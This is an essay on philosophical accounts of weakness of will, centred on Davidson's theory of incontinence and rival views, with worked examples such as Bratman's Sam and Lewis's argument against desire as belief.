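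A committed person is in some ways the opposite of Sam. The first boy would have done what he thought he ought to do rather than what he would enjoy more, while Sam does what he would enjoy more at the moment, against his own view of what is best. For either of them, a single ranking cannot represent both what he chooses and the other ranking he cares about. Hausman would reply that a total ranking already includes commitments, so a boy who politely takes the small apple prefers, all told, to take it. This reply removes the counterpreferential choice by using "preference" more broadly than Sen did.

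Sen's suggestion was to let people rank whole rankings. Sam's three options can be put in six different orders, leaving out ties. Three of them are enough to describe his situation:

- **R1:** abstain, one more glass, finish the bottle. This is the order he judges right.
- **R2:** one more glass, abstain, finish the bottle. His conduct fits this order.
- **R3:** finish the bottle, one more glass, abstain. Someone who wanted as much wine as possible would have this order.

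Sam might place R1 above R2 and R2 above R3. He would then place a considered ranking, R1, above the one he acts on. He need not rank all six orders, since he may have no view about some of them. Sen used such rankings of rankings mainly to express views about which orders are more moral than others.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had made a similar proposal in 1974. In his version of decision theory, people have preferences among propositions. "I smoke" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer abstaining to smoking". A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference. The two preferences are consistent because they concern different propositions.

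This describes a reluctant smoker well, but it does not quite capture incontinence. The judgment in Davidson's definition is about actions, whereas a ranking of rankings is about which preferences to have or act on. If an aunt offered Sam money to lose his taste for wine, he might want to prefer abstaining without thinking it better to abstain tonight. He could also judge it better to abstain tonight without any opinion about what his preferences should be. To represent incontinence, we have to add that R1 ranks highest *because* it is the order in which Sam judges the actions. We also need a reason why he should act on the ranking he places highest, since the formal structure does not require him to.

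### Does a theory of choice need mental preferences?

Philosophers have recently revived the behavioral definition of preference. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprisingly long-lived given the criticism it has faced. Critics usually object that it makes explanation impossible. If "Sam prefers drinking" means only that he chooses to drink, his preference cannot explain why he drinks. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real mental phenomena, which economists can study as physicists study unobservable things such as electrons. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends the behavioral view, arguing that revealed preference theorists should explain choices by unifying them, which means showing how a single choice fits into a wider pattern.

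Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that mental preferences would not explain much anyway. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because on the second morning she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No strict preference between coffee and tea fits both choices, so a model has to rank more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a morning with no meeting and enough time to make it. People seldom have attitudes to anything so specific. Someone half asleep may think only of how good coffee tastes and still make it intentionally and for a reason.

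In Thoma's view, attitudes simpler than overall preferences explain a person's choices. Someone who chooses tea one morning may like the taste of coffee and want to be calm in meetings. We can infer both attitudes from the pattern of her choices, without assuming that she also formed an overall preference for that cup of tea on that morning. If decision theory required such preferences, it would not apply to many ordinary rational choices.

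Hausman replies that actual choices are no more detailed than mental preferences. Someone who has watched Thoma for weeks will still be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet morning because she has a sore throat. Whether we rank choices or attitudes, we have to ignore most circumstances that might matter, which does no harm as long as they do not vary in the case we want to explain. This seems a fair reply to the point about detail, but it does not show that a half-asleep coffee drinker has an overall preference.

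Thoma briefly considers cases like Sam's. She observes that mental preferences and choices differ only when people act against their preferences, and that in those cases the preference does not explain the choice. Sam's judgment that it would be better to abstain indeed does not explain why he drinks. But it may explain why he tells his friend that he should stop, or why he regrets drinking the next day. Without mentioning the judgment, we also could not say what distinguishes him from someone who drinks with a clear conscience. Thoma's behavioral definition lets us mention it, but only outside the decision model.

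Guala rejects both sides. He thinks that preferences are dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. After a bout of food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza three times: once from a gut reaction, once after thinking about it, and once from habit. All three refusals express the same preference. In some agents the mechanism is not psychological at all. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates as follows:

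- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

The committee compares the candidates in pairs by majority vote. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The voting rule makes the committee's preferences circular, even if every member votes as they judge best. Hausman accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this sense, but limits his account to human beings.

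If Guala is right, Sam has a preference for drinking, whether judgment, habit or appetite produced it. Guala's account also suggests a way to distinguish Sam from a compulsive drinker, because preferences respond to costs. Tony, for example, would change his habits if Pizza Vesuvio raised its prices by five dollars. A drug habit that did not respond to cost at all would fall outside the theory, although Guala notes that even addicts usually respond to some extent. Sam would probably put the glass down if drinking it cost him fifty dollars, so his drinking looks like a choice. Watson could answer that Sam's ability to respond to a price does not show that he could have responded to his own judgment.

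The table shows how each reading treats Sam, assuming that he judges it better to abstain and drinks intentionally.

| What "preference" means | What Sam prefers | Can the theory state incontinence? | Is it possible? | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice (Samuelson) | Drinking | Only by adding a judgment from outside the theory | The theory does not rule it out | Not by the theory's standard, if his choices are consistent |
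| A disposition to choose, given beliefs (Guala) | Drinking | Only by adding a judgment from outside the theory | Yes | The theory does not say |
| A total ranking that determines choice (Hausman) | Drinking, if the ranking includes every influence at its actual strength; abstaining, if it follows his judgment | Yes, if preferences are judgments | Not in the model, if preferences are judgments; real people may be exceptions | The model describes choices and does not assess them |
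| An all-things-considered judgment (Bradley) | Abstaining | Yes | Yes | Yes, it breaks the Choice Principle |
| What the agent's own reasons support (Thoma's proposal for theories of rational choice) | Abstaining, if he has weighed his reasons correctly | Yes, if the theory records his judgment separately | Yes | Only if his reasons support abstaining |
| One of several rankings, which the agent can also rank (Sen and Jeffrey) | Drinking, though he ranks the order that puts abstaining first more highly | Approximately | Yes | Only given a further rule to act on the highest ranking |

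## Davidson's view that incontinence is possible but always irrational

On Bradley's theory, Sam can act against his preference because the link between preferring and choosing is a rule, which people can break. Donald Davidson thought the link was tighter. He accepted that people do what they want most (P1) and that they most want to do what they judge better (P2). He was also "absolutely certain" that people sometimes act against a clear judgment with no hint of compulsion, although he admitted that he could not prove it. In his 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson 2001), he argued that these claims are consistent and seem to conflict only because philosophers have misunderstood how people get from their reasons to a decision.

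One of Davidson's examples is trivial. A man has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and at his age they decay slowly, so missing one night will hardly matter. Getting up would spoil his calm and might give him a bad night's sleep, so he judges that, everything considered, he would do better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush is too strong for him, and he gets up. Davidson wanted a case in which someone acts from duty even though comfort is the better option, because he thought philosophers had confused incontinence with giving in to pleasure or ignoring morality.

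### Why reasons do not work like rules

Aristotle's practical syllogism treats a reason as a general rule that the agent applies to a case. Davidson thinks this model fails when there are reasons on both sides. Suppose the man in bed accepts two rules: it is better to do whatever protects his teeth, and it is better not to do anything that spoils his rest. Brushing would protect his teeth and spoil his rest, so he can deduce both that brushing is better than not brushing and that it is worse.

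This contradiction also arises without weakness. A man who stayed in bed, as he judged best, would have started from the same two rules. Anyone who has to lie to save a life faces the same kind of contradiction if they accept that lying is wrong and saving lives is right. Thomas Aquinas had already described the incontinent person as having two arguments, one on the side of reason and one on the side of lust. Davidson objects that this leaves out the most important part of the reasoning, in which the agent weighs the considerations on both sides.

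He finds a better model in weather forecasting. Suppose that when the barometer falls it almost certainly will rain, and that when the sky is red at night it almost certainly won't. One evening the barometer falls and the sky is red. If we read each statement as a rule of the form "if this sign appears, then it almost certainly will (or won't) rain", we can detach the second half of each rule, and we have to conclude both that it almost certainly will rain and that it almost certainly won't.

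Following the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, Davidson says that "almost certainly" describes how strongly a sign supports a prediction, and is not part of the prediction itself. He writes this with an operator that takes a prediction and its evidence together:

- pr(rain, the barometer is falling)
- pr(no rain, the sky is red)

An invented example shows why we can't detach a conclusion from either statement. Suppose the barometer fell on 100 evenings and rain followed on 90 of them, while the sky was red on 100 evenings and rain followed on only 10. If ten evenings had both signs, rain may have followed on all ten or on none, since either fits the totals. Both statements are true, but we can't tell from them what to expect tonight. For that we need a judgment based on all our relevant evidence, *e*, which will be either pr(rain, *e*) or pr(no rain, *e*), and no general formula derives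 it from the judgments about single signs.

Davidson gives reasons for action the same form. A *prima facie* judgment, from the Latin for "at first sight", connects a comparison of two options with a ground for it:

- pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*): in the light of *r*, *a* is prima facie better than *b*.

Davidson considers attaching "prima facie" to the conclusion alone, so that people would conclude "*a* is prima facie better than *b*". But then anyone facing a hard choice would conclude that each option is prima facie better than the other. That means only that each has something in its favor, which does not help anyone decide.

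### From the reasons to the act

Let *a* be staying in bed and *b* getting up to brush. In Davidson's notation, the man's reasoning and action go as follows:

1. pf(*a* is better than *b*, his teeth are strong and getting up would spoil his rest)
2. pf(*b* is better than *a*, brushing protects his teeth)
3. pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*), where *e* is everything he takes to be relevant, including the considerations in lines 1 and 2
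4. *b* is better than *a*
5. He gets up and brushes.

Line 3 is the man's all-things-considered judgment. It does not follow logically from lines 1 and 2, so he reaches it by weighing his reasons. It has the same form as those lines but a larger ground, so he cannot detach "*a* is better than *b*" from it either. Line 4 is what Davidson later calls an all-out judgment, which compares the options without mentioning any grounds. It does not contradict line 3, just as "it won't rain" does not contradict "the evidence points to rain". It would contradict the all-out judgment that *a* is better than *b*, but the man never makes that judgment.

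P1 and P2 concern all-out judgments. In line 4 the man judges that brushing is better, so he wants to brush more than he wants to stay in bed, and he brushes. His action is still incontinent by Davidson's definition, because in line 3 he judges that staying in bed would be better all things considered. P1, P2 and P3 are therefore all true of him.

"All things considered" has to mean everything the *agent* considers. If it meant every truth there is, then whatever was better all things considered would simply be better. Anyone who accepted that staying in bed was better all things considered, but judged brushing better, would be making a logical mistake, and Davidson doesn't want to explain incontinence that way.

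Davidson explains how the man could accept line 3 without concluding that staying in bed is better by distinguishing reasons from causes. A person's reason for a judgment must be among its causes, but a consideration can cause a judgment without being a reason for it. People's beliefs and values can even cause them to reject the option they think those beliefs and values support. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a simpler way of reaching line 4, in which someone forms an all-out judgment from only some of the considerations. A person may judge that eating a cake is best given how delicious it is, and that not eating it is best given both its taste and its effect on their health. If they then conclude from the taste alone that eating it is best, they eat it.

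Davidson also offers a definition that avoids the phrase "all things considered". An agent acts incontinently if they act for a reason *r* but judge some alternative better on the basis of a fuller reason that includes *r*. In the cake example, *r* is the taste, and the fuller reason is the taste and the health risk. The definition also covers people who never weigh everything they consider relevant.

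### The principle of continence

If the man in bed does not contradict himself, we need another explanation of why his action is irrational. Davidson argues that he breaks a rule of rationality, the principle of continence, which requires people to do whatever they judge best in light of all the relevant reasons they have.

Davidson models the principle of continence on the requirement of total evidence, a rule that Hempel and Rudolf Carnap proposed for reasoning from evidence. Under this rule, people should believe the hypothesis that all their available relevant evidence supports. The rule specifies which body of evidence people should rely on when they decide what to believe. It is not part of the logic of probability, which covers only how strongly a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The principle of continence likewise specifies which of their many prima facie judgments people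 should act on. Davidson notes that it may seem odd to order people to believe something, since they may not be able to believe at will. He sees no such difficulty with continence, because the principle requires only actions that people can perform if they want to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the parallel with Agatha Christie's detective Hercule Poirot. Colonel Mustard's ownership of the murder weapon counts against him, but his alibi counts in his favor. Poirot may decide that the evidence he has seen points on balance to Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it, perhaps because he wants more evidence. This illustrates the gap between line 3 and an all-out judgment, but Poirot is not irrational. The man who gets up to brush is more like a detective who thinks all the evidence points to Mustard and then concludes, without further evidence, that the cook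 did it.

Davidson grants that the man has a reason for brushing, since it protects his teeth. Without some reason he would not be acting intentionally. But the man has already counted this reason and found that the reasons for staying in bed outweigh it. He has no reason to let the weaker one prevail. Davidson concludes that incontinent people cannot fully understand themselves and find something "essentially surd", meaning without reason, in their own behavior.

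The principle may be stronger than Davidson needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a rule against doing something other than the action judged best would be enough to condemn incontinence. Someone who judges it best to get up and work but falls asleep first has not performed the action they judged best, but has not intentionally done anything else instead. Davidson's later wording is closer to this weaker rule. It forbids intentionally doing one thing while judging, on the basis of all the available considerations, that something else would be better.

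### Intentions as all-out judgments

In *Intending* (1978), Davidson used the same distinction to explain what an intention is. A desire for something sweet corresponds to a prima facie judgment that eating something is desirable in so far as it is sweet. It cannot amount to the judgment that eating any sweet thing is desirable, because some sweet things are poisonous. Someone who eats a piece of candy treats its sweetness as enough to act on, which corresponds to an all-out judgment. Davidson suggests that the action may even be identical with this judgment.

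Intentions about the future are also all-out judgments, made in light of what the agent expects to happen. For example, Davidson wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, because the trip would have interfered with things he wanted more. His desire gave him a reason to go, but he never reached the all-out judgment that going was desirable.

On this theory, if incontinent people intend what they do, they must also judge that action to be better, because an intention is an all-out judgment. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draw this consequence. It makes Davidson's account of incontinence more demanding than the 1970 essay, which might suggest that incontinent people simply stop at line 3. The man who brushes his teeth must have concluded that brushing is better, as well as failing to conclude that he should stay in bed.

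### The divided mind

The 1970 essay shows that incontinence involves no contradiction but explains little about how it happens. Davidson took up that question in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), with an example adapted from Sigmund Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realizes that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and could still hurt someone. He gets off, goes back to the park, and puts the branch back where it was on the path.

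The man has a reason for everything he does except stumbling. To make this a case of incontinence, Davidson adds that the man thinks going back is not worth the time and trouble. The man also accepts the principle of continence, which is that he ought to do what he judges best. He therefore ought to stay on the tram, but he goes back because he wants to move the branch.

Davidson argues that this desire affects the decision twice. It first counts as a consideration in favor of going back, and the man gives it the weight he thinks it deserves. It then makes him ignore his principle. Wanting to move the branch gives him a motive for ignoring the principle but is not an argument against it, so the desire causes something in his mind without being a reason for it. Davidson compares him to a young man who believes he has shapely calves because he would like to have them. The wish explains the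 belief but is not evidence that it is true.

This makes irrational behavior hard to explain. If we describe the desire as a blind force, like a blow to the head, the man's behavior no longer looks irrational, because blows to the head are neither rational nor irrational. If we describe it as a desire with a content, we expect it to explain his behavior by giving him a reason, but we have just said that it doesn't give him one.

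Davidson points out that one person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. He might grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbor into his garden. His wish causes the neighbor to want a closer look, but it is not the neighbor's reason for coming in, and the neighbor may not know about it. Davidson proposes that something similar happens within a single person, because the mind has partly independent divisions. Each division has its own fairly consistent set of beliefs and desires, and a state in one can cause a state in another without being a reason for it.

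These divisions don't correspond to reason and passion competing for control, since the man on the tram could compare the danger with the trouble only if both considerations were in the same division. Davidson allows divisions to overlap, and he doesn't think of them as little agents or assume that any of them is unconscious. He criticizes Aristotle for supposing that incontinent people lose touch with part of what they know. In a typical case, he says, they know what they are doing, why they are doing it, and why it is not for the best.

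The philosopher John Heil thought that we can explain incontinence better without supposing that the mind is divided. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, which sides with Davidson, reports Heil's example of Wayne, who insults a student against his better judgment. Davidson's own definition gives Heil's criticism some support. He draws a boundary between two divisions of the mind wherever one state causes another without being a reason for it. On that definition, saying that Wayne's mind is divided mostly repeats that his anger made him act without giving him a good enough reason. Davidson concedes that we would still need to know how the divisions developed and how they produce the action.

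Davidson also concedes that this kind of causation is not always irrational. Someone may remember a name by humming a tune, although the tune is no reason to think the name is correct. People who set out to change a bad habit also rely on it, because their reasons for changing come from outside the desires they are trying to change.

### Whose principle is it?

The man on the tram is at odds with himself partly because he accepts the principle of continence. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson says that someone who doesn't accept the principle might seem irrational to us but not be irrational from his own point of view. If so, incontinence is always irrational by the agent's own standards only if every agent accepts the principle.

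In a later essay, *Incoherence and Irrationality*, Davidson argues that every agent accepts the principle of continence, which tells us to do what we judge best, all things considered. We can identify people's beliefs and desires only by how they fit together and lead to action. If a belief never led people who wanted to stay dry to take an umbrella, it would hardly be a belief that it was about to rain. Similarly, if a creature's actions weren't regularly related to its supposed judgments about what was best, we would have no grounds for saying that it made those judgments. Anyone who can act incontinently must therefore follow the principle most of the time, and they violate their own standards when they break it.

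The argument makes it plausible that anyone with a better judgment usually acts on it, but it is less convincing as a defense of a rule without exceptions. Someone who nearly always acts on their best judgment might think it wise to ignore it now and then, and their behavior would still be regular enough for us to know what they judge. Some philosophers hold that incontinence is occasionally rational.

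In *Deception and Division*, Davidson applies the same reasoning to belief. He describes Carlos, who is about to take his driving test. Carlos has failed twice and his instructor is discouraging, but Carlos knows the examiner and trusts in his own charm. He recognizes that the evidence as a whole points to failure. Because this thought is painful, he looks for encouraging signs until he believes he will pass, while still thinking that the evidence is against it. Davidson calls this fault "weakness of the warrant", the counterpart in belief of weakness of the will. It violates the requirement of total evidence.

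### Has Sam reached an all-out judgment?

Michael Bratman invented Sam to show that Davidson's account leaves out some incontinent actions. Sam says that he thinks it would be best to abstain, not just that his reasons favor abstaining, and he seems to have finished weighing the matter. If this is an all-out judgment and Sam believes he is free to abstain, P1 and P2 imply that he will not drink. But Sam is drinking intentionally, so Davidson has to say that he judges abstaining better only in the light of his reasons. Davidson must also say that Sam judges drinking better, which Sam explicitly denies.

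The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Davidson with Hare, since both hold a principle that closely connects judgment with action and both have to redescribe people who seem to be exceptions. The philosopher David Pears calls acting freely and intentionally against an unconditional judgment "last-ditch akrasia". Berkich observes that Davidson can deal with this kind of akrasia only by denying that it is possible.

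Davidson could reply that people often leave out qualifications. Someone who has just read the forecast may say "it's going to rain" and mean only that rain is forecast. When Sam says that it would be best to abstain, he may likewise mean only that his reasons favor abstaining. Some people probably do mean this, but Davidson needs everyone in Sam's position to mean it. The only sign that Sam has left out a qualification is that he is drinking.

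A more ambitious reply would start from the suggestion that an all-out judgment may be identical with an action. If an all-out judgment is whatever evaluation a person's intentional action expresses, Sam's drinking shows that he judges drinking better, whatever he says. This protects P1 and P2, but in much the same way as defining preference by choice protects the claim that people choose what they prefer. Sam still has an unqualified opinion, in the ordinary sense, that abstaining would be better, even if that opinion no longer counts as an all-out judgment.

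The notes to the encyclopedia entry qualify this criticism of Davidson. He said he was not entirely happy with the wording of P1 and P2, so it is an exaggeration to say that his analysis strictly rules Sam out. But he insisted that no rewording would remove the problem. If he allowed exceptions to the principles, Sam could act against an all-out judgment, and so could the man who brushes his teeth. The distinction between conditional and all-out judgments would still describe how people weigh reasons, but Davidson would no longer need it to show that incontinence is possible.

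### Is there room between the two judgments?

Paul Grice and Judith Baker raised a different problem in *Davidson on "Weakness of the Will"* (1985). They doubted that people can judge one option better in the light of everything before them without also judging it better outright. Poirot can hold back from the outright judgment because he expects more evidence. But someone who thinks they have considered enough and that it is time to decide seems to add nothing to "everything I have favors *a*" by thinking "*a* is better". If so, line 3 already commits the man in bed to the view that staying there is better, and he contradicts himself in line 4, which is what Davidson wanted to avoid.

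Davidson had anticipated this worry in 1970. He agreed that people make every judgment in the presence of all their reasons, but denied that they always make it *on the basis* of those reasons. The man in bed has all the information he needs but still has to draw a conclusion from it, and people sometimes fail to draw conclusions they have good grounds for. This seems right, but it shows only that the gap between the two judgments is possible, not that it occurs in everyone who acts incontinently.

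According to Bayne, Davidson replied to Grice and Baker that "all things considered" has several meanings, each with its own sense of "irrational". Davidson also repeated that incontinent people act on some of the reasons that went into their better judgment. Bayne rejects this last claim. Suppose he judges it better to feed a hungry stranger than his dog, but feeds the dog because it has been loyal to him. Bayne objects that the dog's loyalty was never one of his reasons for feeding the stranger. But Davidson's claim doesn't require it to be one, because an all-things-considered judgment is based on the considerations on both sides, and Bayne presumably took the dog's loyalty into account before deciding that the stranger's hunger mattered more.

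Bayne suggests that incontinence resembles G. E. Moore's paradox. The sentence "it is raining, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd, although both halves can be true. Bayne thinks an incontinent person could say, "All things considered I believe that *a* is better, but I don't believe that *a* is better." The comparison helps Davidson in one respect, because it shows that a state of mind can be very odd without being contradictory. But it does not fit Sam, who says without qualification that he *does* believe it would be best to abstain.

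### Judging from a perspective one does not have

Rowland Stout tries to keep Davidson's approach while allowing that Sam's judgment is unconditional. As Stout (2021) explains in *Acting against your better judgement*, people can judge what is desirable from a rational perspective they think they ought to have, even if it is not the one they have. People who act incontinently use that perspective to judge what is really good, but they act on a second judgment, made from their actual perspective, about what appears good.

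On this account, Sam knows how a sensible person would see the wine, and he thinks this is the right way to see it. From that perspective he judges that it would be better to abstain, without the qualification "in the light of my reasons". But tonight he sees things as someone who is depressed and wants comfort, so drinking looks better to him. This account fits Sam's words better than Davidson's does, because it lets him say outright that it would be best to abstain. Since he endorses the sensible person's perspective, he is not just reporting what other people think.

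It is hard to explain why Sam's two judgments don't contradict each other. If he judges outright both that abstaining is better and that drinking is better, his beliefs are inconsistent. If each judgment holds only relative to a perspective, they are consistent, but then the account relies on grounds again and merely calls them perspectives. Stout's distinction between the real and the apparent good suggests an answer. Drinking can look better to Sam without his accepting that it is better, much as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. But then Sam acts on an appearance he does not endorse, and P2, which connects wanting with what people judge better, no longer explains why he wants to drink more than he wants to abstain.

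*Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) claims that Davidson only rephrases the problem when he argues that P1, P2 and P3 are consistent. It proposes keeping P1 and P3 but replacing P2 with a subtler connection between judgment, desire and behavior. Sam could then want the wine more without judging, in any sense, that it would be better to drink it.

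## The view that judging best and wanting most are separate states

Philosophers who reject P2, the claim that people who judge one action better than another also want to do it more, can take Sam at his word. He judges, without qualification, that it would be better to abstain, but he wants the wine more and acts on that desire. P1 and P3 are then both true of him.

P2 seems more plausible than it is partly because "wants more" has two meanings. Watson pointed out in *Free Agency* (1975) that what people most want may not be what finally moves them to act. In one sense, Sam wants most whatever he values most. P2 is then almost trivially true, but P1 is false, because he values abstaining more but drinks anyway. In the other sense, he wants most whatever moves him most strongly. P1 is then almost trivially true, but P2 becomes the bold psychological claim that judgments about what is better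 always determine how strongly people are moved. The two principles rule out incontinence only if "wants more" means the same thing in both.

Doubts about the psychological claim are old. According to Glauser, John Locke changed his account of motivation in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* to hold that the strength of a desire need not be proportional to how good the person judges its object to be.

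### Wants out of proportion

Alfred Mele defended a similar claim in a 1987 book. He holds that how strongly a want moves people may not match how highly they rate the thing they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives several explanations for this mismatch. One is that a reward that seems close can move people more strongly than they think, on reflection, it deserves.

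Suppose that Sam rates a clear head tomorrow at 8 and another glass of wine at 5, and that these ratings stay the same all day. At noon his wants match his ratings. At eleven that night, with the bottle in front of him, his want for the glass has grown to 9. On Mele's view, the nearness of the wine can strengthen Sam's want for it without changing his rating. Socrates also blamed nearness, but he thought it distorted people's estimates, so that Sam would come to rate the glass too highly.

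Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that mood, energy and interest all affect whether people are motivated by what they judge good. Low spirits can make the better option less attractive, whereas nearness makes the worse one more attractive. Bratman's Sam, who is depressed, may see that a clear head would be good and still not feel drawn to it. The teacher who stays on the couch instead of grading papers may be tired rather than especially keen to watch television.

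We can identify nearness and mood before a person acts, so the action isn't our only sign of how strong the want was. If it were, these explanations would be as empty as explaining a choice by a preference defined as choice. If Mele is right, moving the bottle to another room should weaken Sam's want without changing his opinion of wine, and we could ask him for that opinion. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a roundtable of philosophers on the Brains Blog, Haas goes further and replaces "desire" with the technical notions of reward and value from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. She concludes that there are several kinds of weakness of will.

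These explanations also don't need Davidson's divided mind. Henden argues in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* that philosophers have not shown that weakness of will requires one. One person can judge one option best and want another most, just as one person can fear a spider and know that it is harmless. This mismatch doesn't require the two competing selves that some economists use to model temptation.

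### Wants that change for no reason

The philosopher Frank Jackson moved further from the traditional picture in a 1984 paper. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describe his account as bypassing the agent's better judgment. For Jackson, people are weak when their wants change in ways that reason does not direct. Suppose Sam hears that tomorrow's task is cancelled. He now has less need of a clear head, so it makes sense for him to want the wine more. If the smell of the wine makes him want it more without telling him anything new, reason has not directed the change.

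On this account, people can be weak while doing what they judge best. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) discusses the case of Rosemary, who is pregnant and judges on religious and moral grounds that she should not have an abortion. She decides to have one anyway, but backs out at the clinic because she is afraid of the pain. She does what she thinks best, but only by luck, since the fear would have stopped her whatever she thought. Cohen and Handfield compare her to a competitor who has learned to recite pi to 167 decimal places, but whose correct digits on the day are produced by a benefactor secretly working his vocal cords by remote control rather than by his own skill.

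Rosemary's case suggests that P2, even where it holds, leaves out part of what we expect of a judgment. When she leaves the clinic, she judges leaving better and wants it more, as P2 requires. But we also expect the judgment to have helped produce the want, and hers did not.

One objection to Jackson's account is that it leaves no conflict at the time of action, because it relates Sam's wants at one time to his wants at another. Sam might begin the evening wanting to stay sober, then smell the wine, come to want it, and stop thinking about tomorrow. Reason would not have directed this change, but by eleven he would have no judgment left to act against. Jackson could add that the agent must still hold the better judgment when he acts. But then that judgment is what makes Sam incontinent, and the history of his wants only explains how he came to act against it.

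David Hume's view that only desires move people faces a related difficulty. Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that, on this view, people always do what they most desire. If they feel divided about an action, the conflict can only be between what they believe they desire and what they really desire. Sam's conflict is not of this kind, because he isn't mistaken about how much he wants the wine.

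Piper also discusses Stephen Schiffer's attempt to find the conflict among desires. On Schiffer's analysis, weak agents act on a strong desire despite a weaker desire not to. Piper objects that the weaker desire might be the less rational one. Someone who needs rest and gives in to that need, despite a reflective desire to ignore it, hardly seems weak. By Davidson's definition, this person would be acting incontinently if they *judged* it better not to rest, wisely or not, but Schiffer's analysis includes no such judgment. Mele avoids the problem by treating evaluations as distinct from desires, so the two can conflict directly.

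### Are such agents compelled?

Buss and Tenenbaum both object that Mele's agents look like victims of their wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who is horrified by the idea of an action but finds herself doing it, driven by a want that bears no relation to what she thinks of the action. It is doubtful that she acts freely, or even intentionally. If incontinence always worked like this, the view that separates judging from wanting would have explained compulsion rather than incontinence.

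But acting on the stronger want does not by itself mean that a person is compelled. If P1 is true, people act on their stronger want whenever they choose between two things they think they can do. If Sam had put the glass down, he would have been acting on a stronger want to keep a clear head, and nobody would say he was compelled to. His drinking is irrational because his wants do not match his ratings. Whether it is also unfree depends on whether he could have changed the outcome.

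Often people can, by putting the bottle away or thinking about the headache instead of the taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Haug's argument that people with good self-control use their attention to keep competing desires from growing strong enough to need resisting. Watson would ask why Sam did not do this if he was able to. Mele's thesis suggests that, without changing his mind, Sam may have wanted to resist less than he thought resisting was worth. That would explain why he made no effort, but it leaves open whether he could have.

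Watson himself offered another test for compulsion. People who act on a desire are ordinarily trying to satisfy it, but compulsive agents act only to get rid of it, as someone might scratch to stop an itch. Sam drinks because he expects the wine to cheer him up, so by this test he is not compelled. Stocker's tired or dejected people are also unlikely to be compelled, since no powerful desire drives them. The objection still applies to cases like the horrified woman's, but defenders of Mele can agree that she is compelled without saying the same of Sam.

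The Stanford Encyclopedia also raises the opposite worry, that separating judgment from motivation, as extreme externalism does, makes incontinence too easy to understand. A remedy in the spirit of Smith's proposal is to keep P2 as a requirement of rationality, so that Sam's wants ought to follow his judgment even if they do not.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), the American philosopher David Lewis used decision theory to defend Hume's view that desire alone moves people, against opponents who think that a belief about what is good can require a desire. He considered the simplest form of this requirement, that rational people desire something exactly as much as they believe it to be good, and argued that it is inconsistent with how rational people learn.

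Lewis worked with Jeffrey's decision theory, which deals in preferences among propositions. The *desirability* of a proposition A, written V(A), is an average of the values of the different ways in which A could be true, each weighted by how likely it is if A is true:

V(A) = the sum, over every Sᵢ, of P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

Here the Sᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one obtains, P measures the agent's degrees of belief, and P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A. Suppose that, if Sam drinks, he has a 0.8 probability of sleeping badly and a 0.2 probability of sleeping well. He values drinking and sleeping badly at 0.2, and drinking and sleeping well at 0.7. The desirability of drinking is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. We can think of this number as measuring how welcome he would find the news that he is going to drink.

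The desire-as-belief thesis equates desirability with a degree of belief:

V(A) = P(A is good)

For simplicity, the thesis treats everything as either good or not, and measures desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's simplest argument against it, from a paper of 1996, has two stages. The first derives a consequence from the thesis:

1. Before the agent learns whether A is true, V(A) = P(A is good).
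2. If the agent learns that A is true, the thesis must still hold. The standard rule for learning, conditionalization, replaces each probability with the probability given what the agent has learned. So the new V(A) must equal P(A is good | A).
3. Learning A does not change V(A), because Jeffrey's formula already considers only the ways in which A could be true. Later writers call this assumption Invariance.
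4. So P(A is good) = P(A is good | A).

A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent for every rational agent at every time. Finding out that A is true must not change the probability that A is good.

The second stage shows that it cannot. Suppose Sam's sister has applied for a job abroad. Let A be "she gets the job". Sam thinks that A and "it would be good for her to get the job" each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent. By the thesis, the desirability of her getting the job is 0.5. A reliable friend now tells him that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false, and the other three possibilities each rise in probability from 1/4 to 1/3.

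| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She gets the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not get the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Sam's degree of belief that the job would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the desirability of her getting it stays at 1/2, because he has ruled out only a possibility in which she does not get it, and the ways she could get it are all still open and as likely relative to one another as before. The two numbers no longer match, so the thesis is false of Sam, even though he has only learned something in the standard way.

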